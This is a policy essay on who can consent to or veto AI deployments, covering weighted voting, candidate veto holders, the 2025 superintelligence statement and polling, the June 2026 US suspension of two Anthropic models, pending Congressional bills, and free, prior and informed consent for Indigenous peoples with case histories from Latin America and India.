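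Another way to limit the influence of people who are barely affected is to weight their votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to do this, including a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them spread it across decisions as they like. Suppose a city of 100,000 people decides 20 questions a year and gives each resident 100 points. Its 4,000 claimants each put 80 points against a fraud-scoring system, for a total of 320,000. The other 96,000 residents put 5 points on every question, and 65% of them favour the system. The system loses by 488,000 points to 312,000, though it would have won an ordinary vote by 62,400 to 37,600. But if all the other residents favour the system, the claimants lose by 480,000 to 320,000, so weighted voting gives a small group with a lot at stake much more influence but not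 a veto.

The all-affected principle seems right for consultation, because hearing from a few people too many does little harm. A veto needs a narrower boundary, which should include the people the system can seriously harm and be simple enough for a clerk to check. For the welfare office, that could mean everyone who has received or applied for the benefit in the past year. This leaves out next year's claimants, but their interests are much the same as those of the people included.

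### Choosing a holder

Once it is clear who counts as affected, a body has to decide on their behalf. The table compares six candidates by their mandate from the affected people, their competence to judge the system and their independence from the deployer. The ratings are rough because a lot depends on local law and money.

| Holder | Mandate | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Strong for residents with a vote, absent for commuters and many migrants | Can hire experts and hold hearings | Weak if it runs or funds the deployer |
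| Referendum | Strong for the majority | Most voters have little time to study the system | Strong, unless the deployer words the question or pays for the campaign |
| Indigenous government | Strong for its own people, who may still disagree about who speaks for them | Knows the land and the community, may need technical advice | Weaker if it depends on income from the project |
| Union or works council | Staff elect it, job applicants don't | Knows the work, may need technical advice | Good where the law protects representatives from dismissal |
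| Organisation of claimants or patients | Often self-selected | Knows the harm at first hand | Weak if the deployer pays for it |
| Panel chosen by lot | Resembles the population, but nobody authorised it | Good after several weeks of evidence | Depends on who chooses the questions and the experts |

The table leaves out the ability to bargain. A veto improves a system's design mainly because the deployer has to offer something better, but voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the proposal, not negotiate it. A panel that dissolves after its last meeting can set conditions but can't check a year later whether the deployer has kept them. Either group could still make the final decision if a permanent body negotiated with the deployer beforehand and monitored it afterwards.

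A veto holder can also have a good mandate but not represent the people a system could harm. A works council, which staff elect to represent them to their employer, is well suited to hold a veto over software that monitors staff. But it is a poor choice for software that sorts job applications, because the software rejects people who don't work there, and the staff may even gain from it.

Panels have a similar problem. Cohen and Suzor argue that members will often lack both the mandate and the competence to make assumptions about absent people's situations. A panel of fifty drawn from a whole city might include one or two benefit claimants. Drawing it only from the register of claimants would help with competence, but the claimants who were not drawn would still not have given it a mandate.

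There is often no organisation that most claimants have joined, so a deployer tends to consult whoever is easiest to find. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, service providers stood in for families. Warren thinks that where a decision affects a group with no collective body, people should create one. The welfare office could send everyone on its register a ballot to elect a board of claimants. The board would need a budget that the office can't cut because, as Cohen and Suzor point out, organising takes time and money, and many of the people with most at stake have little of either. For fraud scoring, an elected board looks better than any holder in the table, though turnout could be low and nobody seems to have tried it on a large scale.

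### Why clicking "accept" isn't enough

Users' agreement to a deployer's terms doesn't remove the need for such a body, because a person who clicks "accept" agrees only for themselves. They can't agree for the neighbour their doorbell camera films, or for the applicant an employer's software rejects. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business says companies should treat as rights-holders all people whose lives or interests an AI system materially affects. That includes workers who prepare the data and communities that host data centres, whether or not they use the system.

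Even when everyone affected is a user, getting each person's consent doesn't show that they benefit as a group. Suppose an AI tool writes job applications, and each of 100,000 job seekers can save time worth 5 units by using it. Each new user also floods employers with applications, which makes every other job seeker wait longer, a loss of 0.0001 units each and about 10 in total. Each person gains 5 by accepting, whatever the others do. Once they have all accepted, each has gained 5 and lost about 10. They would all be better off without the tool, yet the company can show that every one of them consented.

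Individual refusal doesn't help much when the harm falls on a group. If 95% of claimants let the welfare office analyse their spending, the office can use that data, along with the age, address and family size of the other 5%, to guess how they behave. Individual consent works when a choice mostly affects the person who makes it, as with intimate images. Otherwise, people need a way to refuse together.

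### Models released to the whole world

General-purpose models, which can write, program and give advice on almost any subject, are the hardest case because nobody can know in advance everyone they will affect. Cohen and Suzor note that the affected public shifts and grows as people find new uses for the model. Fung and Gray find the same difficulty in Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit and others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no democratic way to influence him, so one of them sends soldiers. A company that releases a powerful model worldwide is also deciding for people who have no vote in the country that regulates it.

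The most prominent demand for public consent to high-risk AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

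The Statement would reverse the present default, under which developers can proceed unless someone stops them. Under the prohibition, they would have to wait until the public agreed, so silence would count as refusal. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe, but the public could still refuse one that scientists considered safe. However, the Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in", so a legislator writing it into law would have to decide whose agreement counts, how much is enough and who certifies it.

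Referendums in the countries that build the most advanced models would produce real decisions, but they would leave out nearly everyone else. Americans, for example, are only about 4% of the world's population. Approval by national parliaments under a treaty would cover far more people, though many governments don't answer to voters. If every state had to agree, any one could hold out for concessions. The most workable form of public consent is probably approval by parliaments that together represent a large majority of the world's people, with a right to reopen the question when the evidence changes, though this still falls far short of Goodin's ideal.

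### Why a poll isn't consent

Opinion polls would be a much cheaper measure of buy-in, and the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK and that the institute had, but it had polled only Americans. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone who didn't support the status quo. The 64% and 5% add up to 69%, so at least 31% gave neither answer, and some of them may have had no opinion.

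The poll is still good evidence that most Americans have serious doubts, but it can't show consent or refusal, because answering a pollster isn't the same as deciding. Respondents answer a question somebody else wrote, perhaps without having thought about it before, and nothing happens as a result. They can't attach conditions or withdraw their answer later. Nobody authorised the sample to decide for the rest of the country either. For the same reasons, a company couldn't have treated 64% in favour as permission.

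Polls are useful for testing claims of public support and for putting pressure on people who can decide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown. That gives candidates a reason to promise a slowdown, but a decision would still require an election and a law.

### Who could stop a model in 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model away from users worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, against two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic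 switched off both models for all customers.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by 1 July the department had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access to Fable.

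The order affected other companies too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's release to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argued that the president couldn't have imposed licensing without statutory authority anyway. The administration's framework for reviewing new models is officially voluntary, and in October it was still unpublished. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered.

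Three bills in Congress would give the power to block dangerous models a basis in law, though none had passed by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
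| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

In the federal bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the government holds the power to refuse. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. None of the three bills would pre-empt, or override, stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a floor and want states to be free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A state could perhaps give its residents a formal role.

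Companies can also restrict access to their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Such a limit may protect the public, but the company decides when it begins and ends. IHRB says restricted releases like this are one cause of growing concern that a few companies control a powerful technology.

### Whether a government refuses for the public

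There is a good argument that a government's refusal is the public's refusal. An elected government is the only body that is chosen by the whole national electorate and can enforce a decision against a large company. Voters can remove it if it refuses too much or too little. In ARI (2026), a letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other civil-society groups asked for government to have this role, urging that it, and not AI companies, set binding safety standards. No other institution could currently refuse a general-purpose model on the public's behalf.

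The June order illustrates why others disagree. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, the public had no hearing, and the government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported a suspicion that the administration was continuing its feud with the company, which had insisted on limits to the military use of its models. A government with a veto can also hold out for concessions. The Center for Technology and Innovation at the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that an administration that decides whether a company can earn revenue from its model can extract concessions, including over what the model may say. The public also had no part in the government's later decision to lift the controls.

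Both arguments have force, and which one applies depends on how the government uses the power. A refusal can fairly be called the public's if it gives reasons, can be reviewed in court and rests on a law passed by elected representatives. The June order met this standard poorly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those conditions would bring a refusal much closer to a public one. They would do less for an approval, because a regulator that finds a model safe enough has established only that the law allows its release, not that people agree to it.

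Even a perfect American procedure would leave people outside the United States subject to the decisions of a government they can't vote out. The June order shows this, because it was aimed at foreign nationals. They have a strong claim to a say under the all-affected principle but a doubtful one under the all-subjected principle, since the order legally bound Anthropic and not its users. In practice they depend on their own governments, which could refuse a model's release within their borders but can't stop its development in another country. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators currently lack even the power to refuse a release.

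## Free, prior and informed consent: what the rule requires

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is an international standard for Indigenous peoples, and the rest of the public has nothing comparable in disputes over AI. FPIC is detailed enough that someone designing a consent rule for AI could borrow from it. But governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about how binding it is, and it rests on grounds that most groups affected by AI can't claim.

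### The convention and the declaration

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, is a 1989 treaty that binds the states that have ratified it, many of them in Latin America. It requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples and to aim for agreement. According to a United Nations paper (2004), the convention requires only full consultation on development, land and resources, but refers to free and informed consent where a government wants to move people off their land. Even then, Article 16 lets the government move them without consent after a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry, in which they can put their case.

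The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. As a declaration, it doesn't bind states directly, but it sets a higher standard for them than the convention does. In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, attributes the difference to self-determination, a people's right to govern itself. The Declaration builds on that right, which the convention's drafters did not specifically address. The right-hand column of the table follows the Expert Mechanism's reading.

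| Government decision | ILO Convention 169 | UN Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving people off their land | Consent, unless a legal procedure replaces it | Consent (Article 10) |
| Storing hazardous materials on their land | Consultation aimed at agreement | Consent (Article 29) |
| Approving a project that affects their land or resources | Consultation aimed at agreement | Consultation aimed at consent, which may be compulsory (Article 32) |
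| Adopting laws or administrative measures that affect them | Consultation aimed at agreement | Consultation aimed at consent, which may be compulsory (Article 19) |

Articles 19 and 32 leave the most room for dispute. Under a narrow reading, a government complies if it tries in good faith to get consent, even if it fails. The Expert Mechanism interprets the articles as requiring actual consent when the effects are serious enough.

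The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but it carries legal weight because the UN committees that supervise binding human rights treaties use it to interpret them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights collected the committees' decisions in its *Guidance on the right of Indigenous Peoples to free, prior and informed consent* (2026). In a case about mining in Finland, for example, the Committee on the Rights of the Child interpreted its treaty as requiring FPIC. Such decisions strengthen the case for compulsory consent but do not settle it, because states often dispute how far the decisions bind them.

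### Why the right belongs to peoples

Self-determination became a legal right during decolonisation, when subject peoples reclaimed their land and resources along with their independence. FPIC applies the same idea to peoples who live inside a state that others control. According to the Expert Mechanism, FPIC is meant to return control over land and resources, restore peoples' cultural integrity, and reduce the imbalance of power between them and the state. The Expert Mechanism also treats FPIC as a remedy for racial discrimination, because colonial powers had justified taking land with doctrines that Indigenous peoples were too inferior to own it. Some states once recognised the need for agreement. For example, Treaty 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations, refers to consent.

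The right is collective, so individual members can't exercise it. A mining company can't obtain a people's consent by collecting signatures from households, and one family can't refuse on behalf of everyone else.

Courts have extended the right to some peoples who are not Indigenous in the usual sense. The Saramaka of Suriname, who descend from Africans who escaped slavery, won one of the leading cases on consent. But like Indigenous peoples, they have their own territory, culture and institutions. Residents of a city district under facial recognition or people on a benefits register share a risk, and that alone doesn't give them a right of this kind. They have to argue for a veto on other grounds, such as severe harm that they can't avoid, and they are asking a legislature to create a new right, while Indigenous peoples argue that they already have one.

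The procedure for free, prior and informed consent is easier to apply to AI deployments than the right itself, because most of the procedure deals with problems that arise whenever a powerful body asks a weaker one for agreement.

### What makes consent valid

According to the Expert Mechanism, consent counts only if it was free, prior and informed and the people then agreed explicitly. "Free" excludes coercion, manipulation and subtler pressure, such as making people's existing services depend on the consultation. The people should help design the process and can leave it.

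It is hard to judge whether consent is free when a project seems inevitable. Between 1975 and 2015, First Nations in Canada signed benefit agreements for 198 mining projects, but the Expert Mechanism notes that they sometimes signed for projects they didn't want and believed they couldn't stop. The signatures show that the First Nations accepted the terms, but are weaker evidence that they accepted the mines.

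The money a developer offers in return for consent can also buy a few leaders and split a community. To prevent this, the Working Group rules out gifts, payments and other inducements while the people are deciding. It also asks for enough funding for them to hold their own meetings and hire independent experts. The people negotiate compensation and shared benefits only once they have agreed to move to that stage.

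"Prior" means before any decision that allows the proposal to proceed, while the people can still change its design. The Working Group lists permits, contracts and even surveys of the land among the steps that require consent first. The city that wants live facial recognition would therefore have to ask for consent before it signs the contract or runs the pilot. The Working Group also says that no fixed government or commercial timetable should override the people's own. This protects them from being rushed, but it can also delay a project indefinitely.

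To be informed, the people need information about a project's size, pace, reversibility and possible harms, in a language and form they understand. The Working Group adds the alternatives, including not doing the project. Hearing the alternatives would help with the problem Arnstein saw when poor mothers asked for playgrounds without knowing what else they could have had.

The people also choose who speaks for them. This can be difficult where colonial rule destroyed their institutions or scattered their communities, and the Expert Mechanism says the state may have to help rebuild them. The Working Group warns developers against choosing the leaders themselves. It lists common abuses, including parallel representative bodies, hand-picked leaders who favour the project and forged attendance lists. Consent need not be unanimous. A principle common among Indigenous peoples gives extra weight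 to those a project would hurt most, even if they are a minority.

Taking part in a consultation can even be a risk for a people that does not consent. When the Sami reindeer herder Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara brought a case against Norway, the country's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings will discourage peoples from participating. Under the Working Group's guidance, a people that stays away has refused consent. A people can also announce in advance that it will not accept a certain kind of activity, and companies should then not start a consultation about it.

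Finally, the agreement should usually be in writing, and the people must have the chance to consent to each relevant aspect of the project. A general statement that leaves out later phases, or part of the impact, does not meet the Expert Mechanism's standard. The agreement should cover monitoring, disputes and compensation for damage, and set out when the parties will review and renew it. Under such a rule, residents who agreed to a facial recognition pilot would have to be asked again before full use, and again before a software update that let the police search old footage.

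### The dispute over the word "veto"

It is disputed whether this amounts to a veto. The Expert Mechanism affirms that Indigenous peoples may withhold consent, but says that arguments about a "veto" detract from the concept of free, prior and informed consent and undermine its legitimacy. It expects a refusal "to convince the other party not to take the risk of proceeding". A state or company that proceeds anyway enters "a legal grey area" and may end up in court. A strict veto would remove that uncertainty by requiring the project to stop.

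The word "veto" is probably a problem for both governments and Indigenous peoples. To a government, it suggests that one community can block national policy for any reason. An Indigenous people can take it to mean that the decision belongs to the government and they are merely interfering, when self-determination implies that the decision was theirs from the start.

Other UN bodies also differ. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues called FPIC a binding obligation that includes the right to reject a project outright, according to a University of Colorado Boulder brief on the Forum's 2025 session. The UN Global Compact, which promotes responsible business, says the right to be consulted is firmly established but notes that governments and Indigenous peoples interpret FPIC differently. The Global Compact's description is the safer guide to the law worldwide. Anyone who claims a legal power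 to stop a particular project needs something more specific, such as a national statute or a court ruling that applies in the country where the project is located.

The Working Group avoids the dispute by treating a refusal as an answer to one proposal at one time. In its view, the developer may come back with a better proposal, so FPIC is not an unconditional right to block a project forever. But nothing may proceed until the people agree, which in practice gives them an outright veto over the current proposal. Their wishes are also central to whether and when the developer may approach them again. This matters because a developer that could return every month might wear them down.

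### How impact turns consultation into consent

Under the sliding scale, a people's power over a decision grows with the decision's effect on them. Minor measures require consultation. If a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land, the Expert Mechanism says consent is required.

In the leading case, *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that for large-scale projects with a significant impact on a people's territory, the state must both consult the people and obtain their FPIC. It based this requirement on the people's rights to property, cultural integrity and survival. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights later took a similar approach in a case brought by the Endorois of Kenya. Some national courts have made the rule more concrete. Colombia's Constitutional Court treats consent as mandatory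 when a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on its land or threaten its existence.

Whether a project requires consent then depends heavily on who measures its impact. A developer that assesses its own project has an incentive to find the effects modest, so that only consultation is required. The Expert Mechanism therefore starts from the people's own view of the harm. It also counts the cumulative effect of earlier projects, so a small road could require consent if it crosses land that mines and dams have already damaged. The EU AI Act's impact assessment would be a poor trigger for a consent right because the deployer writes it.

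The Working Group rejects the idea that consent becomes compulsory only above a certain level of harm. It argues that the courts identified cases where the duty was especially clear and never laid down a general rule that smaller impacts don't need consent. That is a fair reading of what the courts left open, but it doesn't show that they require consent for smaller impacts. The Working Group still sets a low threshold. Its checklist makes FPIC mandatory if, for example, a project could affect a people's land, cultural heritage, health or development plans. This would prevent developers from playing down the harm to avoid asking for consent, but it would also extend compulsory consent well beyond what *Saramaka* decided.

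### When a government may override a refusal

In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada gave an Indigenous people a veto subject to override. Once the law recognises a people's right to control an area of land, nobody may use it without that people's consent unless the government can justify doing so. As the Expert Mechanism summarises the ruling, the government has to show that:

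- it has met its duties to the people, including the duty to consult them;
- its objective is compelling and substantial, from the point of view of both the wider public and the Indigenous community;
- the project won't substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land;
- the project is necessary and proportionate to the objective.

Suppose a government wants a copper mine on such land and the people refuse. If its main reason is tax revenue, its case would probably fail under the Declaration, since former UN special rapporteur James Anaya argues that commercial gain or raising revenue is not a valid public objective. If the country needs the copper for its power grid, the government has a better objective but must still explain why it can't get the copper elsewhere. Even then, an open pit that made the land permanently useless would violate the protection for future generations.

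The burden of proof lies with the state, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the refusal should stand. This is a far stronger position than Nevada's over Yucca Mountain, since Congress didn't have to prove anything to a court. But in practice, the people must first get their right to the land recognised, which can take years of litigation, and if the government goes ahead regardless, they have to find the money to sue.

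The Working Group wants to remove the override. It says that states should not use a proportionality test to justify a project after a people has refused it, and that any limits should affect only the procedure. This conflicts with the Canadian test. The Working Group worries that broad exceptions for national security, the public interest or proportionality can leave rights that look strong on paper with little effect in practice. Its position follows if the decision belongs to the people. For an affected public without a claim to self-determination, the Canadian test is probably the better model, because it protects a refusal from an impatient government but allows an override when the refusal would seriously harm others.

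### What the 2026 guidance expects of companies

Courts mostly apply these duties to states. The Working Group's main contribution is to spell out what companies should do, especially when the state has carried out its own duties badly. Its five experts drew on submissions from more than 100 states, companies, Indigenous organisations and others. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled the guidance for discussion on 23 June.

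The guidance builds on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies must respect human rights even where national law doesn't require it. A government permit is not enough. If a people has refused consent or was never asked, the Working Group expects the company to stay out. A company that buys an existing mine or concession also takes on responsibility for the missing consent, and has to discuss past harm and the terms of the transfer with the people affected. Investors should ask for proof of consent before investing, and companies shouldn't take a state to international arbitration when it cancels a project to meet its human rights duties.

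These are recommendations, and the Working Group can't fine a company that ignores them. Banks and contracts could still give them practical force. The Equator Principles, which 80 financial institutions had adopted by the time of the Expert Mechanism's study, already required FPIC for projects that harm Indigenous peoples. The rule about acquisitions is perhaps the most useful one to copy for AI. A city that buys a system trained or tested elsewhere would have to find out whether the people involved had agreed, and couldn't leave that to the supplier.

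### Consent over data and AI

The existing rule already covers some uses of AI. Article 19 of the Declaration covers administrative measures, and the Expert Mechanism includes general measures that affect Indigenous peoples in ways they don't affect others. If a welfare ministry introduced fraud scoring that wrongly flagged families who share income under Indigenous custom, the Indigenous people affected could argue that the ministry should have sought their consent first. Whether the ministry also had to obtain that consent would depend on how severe the harm was.

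Data is a harder case because a company can copy a people's stories or recordings without going near its land. A 2025 draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data, including with regard to data collection*, defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. It also says that they have a right, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, to govern such data. The definition is broad and could include a satellite image of a forest as well as a recording of a ceremony.

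Legal support for that right is uneven. The table combines the draft study with the Expert Mechanism's 2018 account of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on the use of genetic resources such as medicinal plants.

| Text | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol | Treaty | Access to traditional knowledge about genetic resources depends on prior informed consent, or on the holders' approval and involvement |
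| World Intellectual Property Organization treaty on genetic resources (2024) | Treaty | Patent applicants must disclose the source of the genetic resources or related knowledge they used |
| American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | Declaration | States are to prevent research on Indigenous peoples without FPIC |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | Declaration | Control over data, by implication from articles on other subjects |
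| CARE Principles, by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance | Ethical standard | Data use should benefit the people, who have authority to control it |

The Nagoya Protocol comes closest to a binding consent rule for AI training data. It might well apply to a company that wanted to train a drug-discovery model on a people's knowledge of medicinal plants. If the same company collected the people's songs, photographs or language from the internet without using genetic resources, none of the treaties in the table would clearly require it to ask for consent.

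Indigenous representatives want to close this gap. At the Expert Mechanism's panel on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the speaker from the Sami Parliament of Norway called for FPIC across the entire life of AI systems, according to the United Nations transcript. She also mentioned the pressure large data centres put on Sami territory. Australia's speaker supported FPIC as a guide for AI governance, but described the aim of data sovereignty as "appropriate control" for First Nations communities, which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. The chair said the panel's recommendations would inform the Expert Mechanism's annual report to the Human Rights Council.

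In its statement to the panel, *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that others were already scraping Indigenous languages, faces and oral histories without consent. It insisted that clicking a box can't replace a collective decision, and asked the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on AI. There are good arguments for a general duty to obtain a people's consent before training a model on its data, but states have yet to make it law.

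Such a duty would also be harder to carry out than the duty to get consent for a mine. Suppose a company wants to train a speech recognition system on a broadcaster's old recordings of an Indigenous language. The broadcaster can license the recordings, and the speakers may have agreed to the original interviews, but neither can consent for the people as a whole. If the people live in several countries, as the Sami do, the company may need agreement from several institutions, which may disagree. Asking for consent after training also gives the people much less control than asking before. They could refuse to let the company use the recordings in its next model, but removing the recordings' influence from a finished model usually means training it again, and if the company has published the model, others will keep their copies.

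## What happened when Indigenous peoples refused a project

Indigenous peoples and governments have fought over mines, oil wells and wind farms for decades, so there is a record of what consent rules achieve. Much of it comes from Latin America, where governments hold "prior consultations" under ILO Convention 169. A government agency runs them and can usually approve the project even if the communities disagree.

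### Consultations that all ended in approval

Torres Wong (2019), in *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva*, reports that every consultation with Indigenous communities over extractive projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico ended in approval. These approvals covered dozens of mining and oil projects in sensitive ecosystems such as the Amazon.

Some of this agreement was probably real. Torres Wong finds that many communities take part in consultations to bargain for money, jobs and basic services that the state has never provided, and that communities opposed to extraction altogether are a minority. Communities with another source of income are more likely to resist. But communities also believed they couldn't reject a project, and they had good reason to. In Mexico, the energy ministry ran consultations on projects it was promoting. State oil companies did the same in Bolivia and,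 at first, in Peru. A community that expects a project to go ahead anyway does best to ask for as much as it can get, so its approval is weak evidence that it wanted the project.

Votes that communities and municipalities organised themselves had the opposite result. Between June 2002, when the Peruvian district of Tambogrande voted on a proposed mine, and November 2012, Latin American towns and communities held 68 votes on large metal mines, and all of them produced large majorities against mining. In both records, we can predict the result from who called the meeting. Opponents tend to organise a vote where they expect to win it, while governments have often skipped consultation where they expected opposition, so neither record shows how many communities would accept a mine if they were free to refuse it.

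A community may also gain money or safety from a consultation that cannot stop the project. In *Participation on the Edge*, Zaremberg and Torres Wong compared projects with and without consultation in the same three countries. They looked at whether communities kept extraction off their land, shared in its profits and suffered less state repression, and found that in many cases communities did not get all three.

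In *From the implementation gap to Indigenous empowerment*, Wright and Tomaselli (2019) found few successes in the rest of the region. Common faults included short deadlines, missing documents, false declarations and leaders who did not represent their communities. Costa Rica was an exception. Its government spent more than 24 months consulting Indigenous peoples on the rules for future consultations, and 22 of the country's 24 peoples consented. In Peru, some communities have stopped projects by refusing to take part in consultation, but the Constitutional Court has ruled that consultation is more an obligation for Indigenous peoples than a right.

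### Drawing the affected area narrowly

An agency can avoid consultation by deciding that a project affects no Indigenous people. Peru passed a consultation law in 2011, but according to Sanborn and Paredes, the government had held no consultations on mining decisions by January 2015, although as many as 40 concessions involved resources under land that Indigenous peoples owned or occupied.

In Putumayo, in southern Colombia, the interior ministry counted a community as affected only if its officially recognised land overlapped an oil project's "area of direct influence". It found no overlap for the Nasa and Awá peoples, so the government licensed the project in 2009, an expansion in 2010 and another 100 wells in 2014 without consulting them. Hundreds blocked the site, and clashes had wounded 48 people by late September 2014.

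Colombia's Constitutional Court later rejected the ministry's map. In 2016 it found that the project harmed water sources far beyond the official area, and that the Nasa depended on places outside their formal boundaries. In 2018, nine years after the first licence, it held that the government should have consulted the Awá before all three approvals. The court ordered a consultation in both cases but let the oil wells keep running because of their importance to the economy.

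The Peruvian state went further and redrew the borders of a planned national park. It had agreed on them with the Awajún and Wampis peoples in 2004, but the park it created in 2007 was 58% smaller, which left room for the company Afrodita to explore for gold. The company's owner later divided the concessions among several firms so that looser rules for small-scale mining applied. A state agency classified part of the land as "abandoned", a label the rules allowed for Indigenous land without a formal title. In 2019 a court in Lima cancelled 111 mining concessions in the two peoples' territory and ruled that living near a project, or being at risk from it, could be enough to require consultation. By then exploration had done considerable harm.

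In Bolivia, the Guaraní were never consulted about the Gran Chaco gas plant. The environment ministry put the plant in a lower category of environmental impact that didn't require consultation, and the state oil company reported that it stood on private land. The Guaraní blocked the site in June 2012 and threatened to shut a major pipeline. They obtained social programmes and development money, and the plant began test operations in 2014.

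AI deployers could easily do the same. A police force could count only the residents of streets with its cameras, or a ministry could split a fraud-scoring system into pilots too small to require an assessment. A consent rule therefore needs someone other than the deployer to decide who is affected. The Colombian court corrected the map but never stopped the wells, so the rule also needs a court that can suspend the project during a dispute.

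### Manufactured consent

Companies have also found ways to produce agreements that only look like consent. In *Governance capture and socio-environmental conflict*, which draws partly on more than 120 interviews in Brazil and Peru, Gamu and Soendergaard (2023) argue that mining companies understood free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a veto and promoted a milder version of it. In 2006, for example, the World Bank's private lending arm adopted a standard of free, prior and informed *consultation*, with "broad support" from the community as the test. Full consent requires a visible act such as a ballot, but a company can claim broad support based on private deals with a few local leaders.

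Many of these deals are impact-benefit agreements, in which a company promises payments, jobs or infrastructure in return for support. They are usually confidential, and no state agency oversees the bargaining. Gamu and Soendergaard think these agreements can divide a community, because people who receive benefits have more to lose by criticising the project. This is plausible but hard to test while the terms are secret. Payment alone doesn't make consent false, since the Nordic towns that accepted nuclear waste also bargained for money. But their elected councils made the decision and could have refused. A villager who signs a private agreement for a project that already looks inevitable doesn't have that power.

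Even a unanimous result can be misleading if it comes from only some of the people who consider themselves affected. In May 2025 Ecuador's Chamber of Mining announced that 100% of the inhabitants of San Pedro de Escaleras, a small community, had approved a mine planned by the Canadian company Dundee Precious Metals. Herrera's *Communities, environmental groups voice concerns about controversial consultation process approval* describes the concerns that affected communities then raised about the process. In October the government revoked the mine's environmental licence after large protests in the city of Cuenca over the city's water supply.

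### Four refusals

The best-known successful refusal took place in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India. The mining company Vedanta had built an alumina refinery there and planned, with the state's mining corporation, to supply it from a bauxite mine on a hilltop that the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred. The environment ministry refused permission in 2010, and the state corporation challenged the decision in the Supreme Court. In April 2013 the court ordered village assemblies to consider whether the mine would infringe their religious and other rights, and told the ministry to consider their conclusions in its decision. The state government chose only twelve of the many villages in the hills. All twelve rejected the mine that summer, and the ministry denied clearance in January 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected the state's request for new assemblies.

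Work at the Escobal silver mine in Guatemala stopped years before the Xinka people refused the project. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Guatemala* reports that the mine opened in 2014 without their consent and that a court suspended it in 2017 after recognising violations of their rights. Protesters were also blockading the mine by then. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the suspension would stay in force until the government had consulted the Xinka, which gave them a suspensive right. Pan American Silver, a Canadian company, acquired the mine in 2019.

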